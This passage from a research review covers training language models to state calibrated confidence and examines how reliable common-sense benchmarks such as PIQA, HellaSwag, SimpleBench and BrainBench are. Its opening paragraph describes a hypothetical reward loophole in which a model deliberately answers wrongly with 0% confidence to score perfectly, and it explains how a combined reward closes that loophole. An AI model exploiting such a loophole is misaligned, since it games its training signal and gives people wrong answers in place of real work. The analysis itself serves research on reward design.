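Rewarding low squared error alone creates a loophole, because p(1 − p) is also zero when p is zero. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

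y − (q − y)²

and its expected value is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

When the model states its true probability of being right, p, this equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% scores zero.

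Some proper scoring rules don't have this property. Under the logarithmic score, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.67, which outweighs the 0.6 points expected for correctness, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can provide a similar guarantee if their penalties are bounded.

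### Training on accuracy and confidence together

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained one version with a reward only for right answers and another with the combined reward. They then tested both on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense (CommonsenseQA).

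| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

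The model rewarded only for right answers scored as a model would if it always stated 100% confidence. It was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was at chance. Training with the combined reward reduced accuracy very little and produced useful confidence estimates on subjects not covered in training.

Much of the gain came from a more realistic average level of confidence. On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On new subjects, the ECE was still large at 0.21, and the model often gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

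Damani and colleagues had the models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence as a number, but the reward affected calibration more than the analysis did. Adding the analysis to the accuracy-trained model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the combined reward raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training on mathematics gave weaker results. The combined reward lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model matched that and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On new subjects, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.25, while accuracy was 50.9%, slightly below the 52.5% of the model rewarded only for right answers. Brief fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but cut accuracy on new subjects to 43.8%.

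Wang and colleagues' similar training didn't improve AUROC, perhaps because their reasoning model's stated confidence was rarely low to begin with. Damani and colleagues started from a model trained only to predict the next word, which may have left more room for change.

Training for accuracy doesn't necessarily destroy the information needed for a confidence score. In Damani and colleagues' accuracy-trained model, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, even though the model's stated confidence was useless. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes right and wrong reasoning easier to separate by confidence once the reasoning is complete. Confidence measured before the reasoning starts can behave differently.

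Training a model to reason does not guarantee that its expressions of doubt are informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and finds that this training makes models admit uncertainty more often. These admissions were often unrelated or negatively related to correctness, while well-calibrated confidence was among the best signs of a right answer.

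### A final score or a warning during reasoning

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same combined reward, written differently. A right answer at confidence p earns 2p − p², and a wrong one earns −p². They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on five sets of factual questions. In their comparison with other methods, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Exact-match accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Fine-tuning the model to reproduce confidence labels, much as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3, also reduced overconfidence but lowered accuracy to between 21.1% and 22.4%.

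The ECE after training was higher in some of the paper's other evaluations, reaching 0.133 in a test on 500 questions. Combining the average confidences for right and wrong answers shows that the trained model was underconfident by about 21 points on TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of the time, and overconfident by about 16 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right 28% of the time. The hard-easy pattern therefore persisted after training aimed directly at calibration.

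A second experiment trained the model to write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning, while there was still time to look something up. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and −2 without it. Leaving the marker out is worthwhile when

5p − 2(1 − p) > 3.5p

which means when p is above about 57%. The reward therefore contains an abstention threshold of the kind Kalai and colleagues describe, except that the model still gives an answer.

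After training, the model used the marker more often and less selectively across six factual sets. The paper's figures imply that the marker's share rose from about 46% to 82% among wrong answers and from 3% to 36% among right ones. Accuracy increased from 17.7% to 28.5%, but only 59% of the untrained model's responses contained a final answer line, compared with nearly all of the trained model's. The improvement could therefore come entirely from finishing the answer in the required format.

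Guo, Gu and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on a Qwen model. With the confidence reward, the model reached an ECE of 0.039, but mostly by stating low confidence, and its accuracy was only 21.1%. They tested only factual questions, so their results are a narrower check on transfer than those of Damani and colleagues, who tested a mix of subjects.

### Rewarding good judgments about confidence

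Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), at Yale and Google, wanted models to express faithful confidence, which matches how consistently the model gives an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they had models state a confidence for each sentence and compared it with agreement across sampled responses. They also rewarded correctness and ordinary calibration, so that the model wouldn't become more faithful by getting worse at either.

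The new element was a second judgment. The model predicted what share of its confidence scores would be faithful, and the researchers compared this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

For responses that were more faithful than average, they multiplied the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If 80% of a response's scores were faithful and the model had predicted 50%, Z would be 0.91 and the multiplier 1.91. A perfect prediction would give a multiplier of 2. This reinforced faithful responses more strongly when the model had accurately predicted how faithful they were.

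Liu and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA. They chose half from those where the model rated its own faithfulness highest and half from those where its rating was lowest. The table gives average faithfulness (1 is perfect) across ten test sets. Some covered mathematics and other subjects absent from the training.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
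| Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the second judgment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the second judgment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both with prompts designed to improve faithfulness. Training on mathematics problems or answerability questions instead of PopQA still gave averages of 0.80 to 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on one training set.

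The paper's largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, 63%, was for Qwen, where the ordinary method did worse than no training. The gain for Llama was about 9%. The multiplier also gives faithfulness extra weight whenever Z is above zero, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of accurate self-judgment.

### A failed plan and a partial rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach a small model how reliable its answers were without reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the label depends on how many answers are correct, so ten identical wrong answers would get 5%. Each label applied to a single question, unlike Lin and colleagues'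 labels for GPT-3.

Under the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. This removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low confidence labels. Nearly all the remaining labels were 95%, so the model had almost no examples showing when to state low confidence. After training, its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, at which point the plan's rules required Cacioli to stop.

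In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same labels in random order stayed at chance (0.501), so practice at stating numbers can't explain the improvement. The 0.774 was also higher than the score for a measure based on token probabilities (0.701), but lower than that of the best linear probe of the original model's activations (0.837).

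The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so its confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were badly calibrated. Its accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The filtered version had lost just as much, so the false answers in the new training set probably weren't the main cause of the drop.

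On MMLU, AUROC rose more modestly, from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a gain that is hard to attribute to trivia training. The model had changed how it wrote its answers, and Cacioli needed a different program to extract them. The comparison with the control model is inconclusive because the program could extract an answer from only 66 of that model's 498 responses.

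## GPT-3 and PaLM on common-sense tests

GPT-3 and PaLM gained a reputation for common sense from tests on which guesses can also earn points. On some of these tests, a model can beat chance by spotting which options look odd. Later researchers found that such problems contributed to several of the best-known scores, but not all.

### GPT-3's scores in 2020

Four of the tests Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 show the range of its results. One question in PIQA, the test of physical common sense, is how to make Halloween lanterns. The right choice is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each.

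A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose meaning can't be determined from grammar alone, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small." Here "it" means the suitcase, but if "small" were changed to "big", it would mean the trophy. Brown and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the rest of the sentence. WinoGrande is a larger set of similar items, selected to be hard for models. In one item, someone navigating with a GPS and a map gets lost when one of them "got turned off", which must be the GPS because a map can't be turned off.

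OpenBookQA questions have four options each and lean towards school science. In one, a person walks in the opposite direction to a compass arrow, so they must be walking south.

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best fine-tuned model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.5% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 79.4% |
| Winograd | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| WinoGrande | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
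| OpenBookQA | 57.6% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 87.2% |

GPT-3 set a record on PIQA without fine-tuning, though people scored more than 10 points higher. On WinoGrande, people scored 94.0%, over 16 points above GPT-3. Including solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's scores by 7 or 8 points on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA but hardly at all on the other two tests.

Brown and colleagues called the results on common-sense reasoning "mixed". They noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with "common sense physics" questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. PIQA is meant to measure this kind of knowledge, so there was already some reason in 2020 to doubt that a record score on it meant a firm grasp of the physical world.

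### Test items in the training text

The huge sample of the web used to train GPT-3 could have included the tests. OpenAI had meant to remove any overlap before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then scored GPT-3 again on the items with no overlap.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, flagged 29% of PIQA examples as possibly overlapping with the training data, and GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the rest. The paper flagged 45% of Winograd examples, and the score on the rest was 2.6% lower. A manual check of the Winograd matches found 132 of the 273 schemas in the training text, though in a different format. The paper marked both results with an asterisk.

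Brown and colleagues defend the PIQA score fairly well. The test came out after OpenAI had collected the training text, and its answers were hidden. The training text did contain some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the items taken from web pages may be easier. Brown and colleagues said they couldn't prove this. Even if the whole drop came from memory, though, GPT-3 would still have roughly matched the previous best.

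The Winograd score is harder to defend, since nearly half of the test was in the training text. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) accepts that language models had beaten the test, but suggests that their success partly reflects flaws in how it was designed and carried out. The paper still counts common-sense reasoning among the major unsolved problems of AI, which was a reasonable view in 2022.

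A model can also benefit from having seen other examples of a task, even if it has never seen the test items. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for this in 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3. They compared test sets released before each model's training text was collected with sets released afterwards. Models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer significantly more often on the older sets. A fine-tuned model's accuracy showed no relation to the year a set was released, which suggests that the newer sets weren't harder.

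Li and Flanigan describe this method as likely to catch contamination but prone to false alarms. Only a few of their 16 classification datasets test common sense. In COPA, a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, and WNLI is built from Winograd schemas. Li and Flanigan didn't test PIQA or PaLM. The evidence of contamination is also stronger for later versions of GPT-3 than for the original. From version davinci-001 to davinci-002, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones.

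### Choosing an answer without the question

If a test measures reasoning about a situation, a model that isn't given the situation should do no better than chance. To check this, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to score each answer option with and without the question.

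| Test | Chance | Options only | Question and options | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 |
| Social IQA | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 |

Gopher got most of its PIQA score from the answer options alone, without seeing the question. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-3, but Gopher's 80.5% with the question matches GPT-3's score without examples, so GPT-3's record on PIQA probably depended on similar cues. On WinoGrande, the options alone barely helped Gopher, so GPT-3's 77.7% there is better evidence of common sense than its higher score on PIQA.

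The baseline also changes how we should interpret the gains from model size. From the smallest model in the Gopher family (44 million parameters) to the largest, the PIQA score rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 points without it. Larger models had mostly become better at telling right options from wrong ones without the question.

Some of that ability may itself be common sense, though. Blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is strange whatever the goal, and a model that gives it a low probability could be drawing on knowledge about tin cans. The options-only score therefore mixes knowledge of the world with cues from style and length. In a later test consistent with this, Chizhov and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 12B only the answer options from PIQA and from the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected version. The model scored 77.1% on the original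 and 79.7% on the corrected version, so the corrections didn't remove the effect. However, the corrected set has only 100 items.

Li and colleagues also extrapolated from their six model sizes to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people. They got at least 1.4 trillion parameters for HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion for the other three tests. Size turned out to be a poor predictor. In Chizhov and colleagues' figures, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which has 32 billion parameters and is about a ninth of Gopher's size, scored 92% on HellaSwag when it could see all the options together, within 4 points of people.

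### The same model near chance

How researchers ask the questions can matter more than which model they test. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, text-davinci-003 (a later version with instruction training) and ChatGPT on 100 questions from each of several tests. They listed the options in the prompt and told the model to choose. They also gave GPT-3 four solved examples.

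| Test | GPT-3, Brown and colleagues | GPT-3, Bian and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 82.8% | 48% | 77% | 78% |
| Winograd | 88.6% | 46% | 78% | 78% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.4% | 22% | 65% | 73% |

With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by 10 points, but not by 35 or 43. GPT-3 most likely could not handle the format. Bian and colleagues suggest that instruction training helped the newer models use common sense better. But text-davinci-003 did no better than the original GPT-3 did in 2020, when Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options. On these tests, instruction training may mainly have taught the model to pick from a list.

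*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, had the same problem. Its scores often agreed with published ones, but on some tests they differed widely, and sometimes the models' ranking changed. The researchers excluded the tests where the ranking changed. When they read the outputs, they found that the scores depended on whether models followed the answer format.

ChatGPT also had difficulty with the format, because it sometimes declined to choose an answer. On Social IQA it scored 62%, compared with 71% for text-davinci-003, but 13 of ChatGPT's 100 replies were of the kind "it is not possible to determine", which Bian and colleagues counted as errors. Without those replies, ChatGPT was right 71% of the time. Accuracy scores penalise abstaining here, as they do on the factual tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

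### PaLM and written-out reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the solved examples in the prompt. They added a few sentences of reasoning between each example's question and answer, and the model then wrote similar reasoning for new questions.

One of the StrategyQA examples is whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water, so it would float and the answer is no. In a CommonsenseQA item about where Sammy would go to be where the people are, the reasoning is that, of the options, only "populated areas" would have a lot of people.

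The table compares the largest PaLM with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with instruction training.

| Test | PaLM, answer only | PaLM, with reasoning | GPT-3, answer only | GPT-3, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.1% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| StrategyQA | 68.6% | 77.8% | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| Working out dates | 49.0% | 65.3% | 43.8% | 52.1% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 80.5% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
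| Planning a robot's actions | 80.8% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 87.5% |

The main text of the paper gives PaLM's StrategyQA score as 75.6%, not 77.8%. Both figures are above the previous best of 69.4%. On the sports sentences, PaLM scored 95.4%, well above an unaided sports enthusiast's 84%. On CommonsenseQA, PaLM gained less than 2 points, while GPT-3 lost 6.

Wei and colleagues concluded that written reasoning helps only very large models, with around 100 billion parameters, but their own common-sense results don't quite fit this. With written reasoning, the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, got slightly worse on StrategyQA but improved by about 20 points on the sports test.

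It is also debatable how much of this is common sense. In one of the sports sentences, João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. Rejecting it requires knowing that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship belongs to American football. Many adults with good common sense would not know this. Beating an enthusiast on such items shows a very good memory for names and an ability to combine two facts.

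In a passage quoted in *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023), the computer scientist Ernest Davis writes that most common-sense benchmarks contain a lot of common knowledge, as opposed to common sense, and that many contain obscure encyclopedic facts. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), his 2023 survey covered 139 benchmarks and also found noisy labels, narrow coverage and a lack of clarity about what the tests measure. Do and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the questions in CommonsenseQA rely on knowledge other than common sense. Still, CommonsenseQA is closer to everyday life than sports trivia, and it is the test on which reasoning helped PaLM least.

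### What the written reasoning contributed

A longer prompt that includes reasoning could improve answers in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested three alternatives, mainly on arithmetic. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. In the second, it wrote a row of dots, which gave it the same extra computation without any content. In the third, it gave the answer before the reasoning, so only the reasoning in the prompt's examples could help the model use relevant knowledge in its answer.

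None of these alternatives helped much on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% with ordinary examples, 14.3% with reasoning, and between 5.4% and 6.4% with the alternatives.

The common-sense checks were fewer. Wei and colleagues ran the dots and the late reasoning on three of the five tests.

| Test and model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Dots | Reasoning after the answer |
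|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LaMDA | 21.5% | 26.8% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Sports, LaMDA | 59.5% | 85.8% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Robot planning, PaLM | 80.8% | 91.7% | 74.2% | 83.3% |

On sports questions, LaMDA had to write down the facts before answering to improve much, and it gained little when the same facts came after the answer. Its score also depended on who wrote the reasoning in the examples. With reasoning written by two other members of the team, LaMDA scored 75.4% and 81.1%, below the 85.8% it reached with the original reasoning but far above the 59.5% it scored without any.

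There is no such check for StrategyQA or CommonsenseQA. Wei and colleagues also didn't examine whether the reasoning behind right answers on the common-sense tests was sound. They did this for arithmetic, and found correct reasoning behind 48 of 50 right answers from LaMDA. But they warn that the same can't be assumed for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where a model can much more easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

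### A vote among several answers

A model that writes its reasoning can take a wrong turn early on and never recover. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the a with the largest Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The count uses only the final answers, so chains that reason differently but reach the same answer add to the same total.

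If each of a model's reasoning chains has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote among 40 independent chains is right about 90% of the time. If each chain has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 10% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but makes a wrong answer more likely when most chains are wrong.

| Test | PaLM, one chain | PaLM, vote | GPT-3, one chain | GPT-3, vote |
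|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| StrategyQA | 75.3% | 81.6% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| ARC, easier science questions | 95.3% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| ARC, harder science questions | 85.2% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 here is code-davinci-002, a version trained on program code. Accuracy rose most on StrategyQA, by about 6 points for both models. It again rose little on CommonsenseQA, where both models stayed about 10 points below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 91.2%. PaLM's mistakes on CommonsenseQA may have been mostly persistent ones, or the answer key may have listed only one of several reasonable options as correct, but the scores alone don't show which.

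Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which PaLM assigned higher probability. After they corrected for length, PaLM scored 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, the same as with a plain vote, because it gave nearly all its chains similar probabilities. They took this as a sign that PaLM was poorly calibrated and that its probabilities didn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones, although agreement among the chains did.

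### Faulty items in HellaSwag

HellaSwag was created because models improved too quickly on an earlier test, SWAG. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models under 60%, but Google's BERT reached 86% soon after the test appeared. *HellaSwag* (2019) concluded that benchmarks have to change as models improve. For the new test, a language model wrote wrong endings for short passages, and the researchers kept those that fooled models but not people. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag in 2020, compared with 95.6% for people.

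The wrong endings came from the original GPT, which was very weak by later standards. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 public items and checked a sample against human labels. Gemini labeled the wrong options as containing grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of items and utterly implausible wording in 85.1%. One option recommends replacing a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats, which a model can reject without knowing anything about cars.

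When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passages and left only the endings, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Ten models all chose correctly on 18% of the items. Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, because models often repeated their wrong choices too. The researchers conclude that the passage is not decisive for most items.

That criticism goes a little too far. Qwen 2.5 32B got 92% right with the passages and 70% without them. Its two sets of choices agreed on 70% of the items, but scores that high would produce about 65% agreement even if the choices were unrelated. The passages raised its score by 22 points, about the same as for Gopher. The criticism is stronger for smaller models, where agreement is well above what unrelated choices would give.

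Chizhov and colleagues grant that the intended ending is still the most plausible in the great majority of items. They think HellaSwag remains useful alongside other tests as a rough signal during development, but not as a measure of common sense or as the basis for choosing a model. Developers have kept using it, including in the reports on Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

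A flawed test could still be useful if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined this with 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, a cleaned or reworded version of each, and eight other tasks.

Except for the reworded WinoGrande, the cleaned versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals, so a test can evidently have many bad items and still rank models similarly. None of the cleaned versions was reliably better at predicting performance on other tasks. The original WinoGrande was much better than the reworded version at predicting which models would do well on questions about people's false beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.88, versus 0.35).

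The bigger problem is that a model's rank on a common-sense test predicts little about its rank on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on a common-sense test with the top three on another task, and the two lists shared about one model on average. To see whether common-sense scores help predict task results, they predicted each model family's results from those of the other five. The scores explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on false beliefs and 45% on a test of physically plausible stories, while model size and scores on grammar, science and mathematics explained almost none. But for sarcasm and for a test of what speakers mean in social situations, the predictions were less accurate than assuming the average. Tests of social or physical common sense also did not reliably predict performance on tasks of the same kind.

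These figures come from few models and some very small tasks, one with 31 items. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and the other scores, no single correlation was statistically significant, though 23 models may be too few to detect one. All the models are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026. The study gives little support for treating a high PIQA score as evidence of general common sense, but it does suggest that the tests measure something real and narrow.

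### Close to the ceiling

By 2022, PaLM with voting scored 96.4% on the easier ARC questions, which left little room for a better model to score higher. On PIQA's 1,838 public questions, two equally good models with scores near 95% can easily differ by a percentage point by chance.

Researchers call such a test saturated, and by 2026 they had ways to measure this. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an index by Akhtar and colleagues, which compares the gap Δ between the scores of the top five models with the statistical error in that gap:

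saturation = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

The index is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation, if the gap is a fifth of its error, and close to zero if the gap is three times its error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses a simpler rule, under which a test is saturated if the best models are near the maximum and the median model is less than 0.05 behind on a normalised scale.

Faulty items further lower the score that a model with perfect common sense could expect. Gemini found more than one correct ending in 8.0% of HellaSwag's items and a wrong answer key in another 1.1%. If such a model picked at random between two equally good endings, it would lose about 4 points on the first group and 1 on the second, and score about 95%, almost exactly the human score. A model that scores 98% would have to be better at predicting the answer key, a skill the test was not designed to measure. Better editing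 can't always fix this, because some everyday questions have no agreed answer.

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually write new questions, either harder ones or easy ones that models still miss, as in SimpleBench. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead reuses questions that the strongest models all answer correctly, comparing the written responses in pairs to see whether the better response tends to come from the more capable model. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these comparisons still provided some information that the scores no longer did. This advantage shrank as the researchers required more of the strong models to have solved a question.

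## Easy questions that newer models still get wrong

As models began to score near the maximum on tests like PIQA, some researchers started writing questions that people should find easy but models still miss. SimpleBench launched in 2024, BrainBench followed in March 2026, and Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Newer models do far better on such questions than 2024 models did. Their remaining mistakes are hard to interpret because the models could be lacking common sense, using it unreliably, or failing for another reason, such as misreading a picture.

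### SimpleBench and its human baseline

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each, and that a model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. The standard prompt is an instruction to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer. In the September 2024 version of the test's website, *Simple Bench*, Philip explained that all the questions were private to prevent contamination.

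| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| o1-preview, at the test's launch | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable, June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |

Guessing would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7% on the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025. That is below chance, so it probably wasn't guessing and seems to have been biased toward the wrong options, as one would expect on trick questions.

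Claude Fable is the top model named in the site's introduction, 1.8 points behind the nine people's score of 83.7%. The test's author wrote in the newsletter Signal to Noise that new scores would appear first on a separate page, so a later model may have passed the human score. That would be only weak evidence that the model does better than people on the test, because the human figure is so uncertain.

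Epoch AI notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions. If each answered 25, there were 225 answers in all. Even if all 225 were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) = 0.048

or about 5 points either way. The human average could then be anywhere from 79% to 89%, which includes Claude Fable's score. The real margin is wider, because someone who sees through one trick question will probably see through others. If people's true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a sample of nine has a margin of about 8 points.

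Claude Fable's score also has a margin of about 5 points, if we treat the 213 questions as a sample of all the similar questions someone could write. Repeating each question five times doesn't reduce that part of the error. SimpleBench therefore can't show whether Claude Fable is better or worse than an ordinary person at this kind of question. These margins are far too small to explain the 40-point rise since o1-preview.

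The questions were also harder for people than their author expected. Philip wrote in 2024 that people could score above 90%, but the nine who took the test averaged about 83%.

### Whether to walk or sail

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular kind of mistake. In one question, the owner of a boat that needs repairs asks whether to walk or sail to the repair dock, which is 100 metres along the shore. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock for the repairs. A model that recommends walking has treated this as a question about how a person should travel a short distance. Walking is usually the sensible answer to such questions, and a model can learn that pattern from many examples without learning to check what the trip is for.

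The item resembles a question from the company Opper AI, which asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most recommended walking.

Tang tested eight models in both English and Chinese. The table's third column shows the share of questions a model got right on every attempt, and the fourth shows its accuracy on the rest, calculated from Tang's totals.

| Model | Accuracy | Right every time | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy in Chinese |
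|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 24% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% | 22% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% | 25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% | 39% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 28% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 21% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% | 17% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% | 21% | 32.3% |

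The paper describes ten attempts at each question, but its results table lists 300 answers per model, which works out to three per question. Each model's category scores are also multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with five questions per category and three attempts at each.

With only 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, or 10 for the GPT-4o models. The gap between GPT-4o and the newer models is large enough to be reliable despite this. Tang's suggestion of fundamental differences between the Claude and GPT families isn't well supported, because it rests partly on Claude Haiku 4.5's lead of only 3.6 points over GPT-5.4.

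Most of the mistakes were persistent, although Tang takes the gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign that models reason somewhat randomly. If Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had been 80.3% likely to answer each question correctly on any attempt, it would have got all three attempts right on 52% of the questions (0.803³), but it did so on 74%. On the remaining 26 questions it gave 19 right answers out of 78, so it must have missed between 7 and 16 of them on all three attempts.

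GPT-4o's mistakes were even more consistent. In the category about objects that have to be present, which includes the boat question, all 15 of its answers were wrong. Random guessing would get about half of these either-or questions right. Sampling agreement, which measures confidence by how often repeated answers match, would give GPT-4o a very high confidence score in this category.

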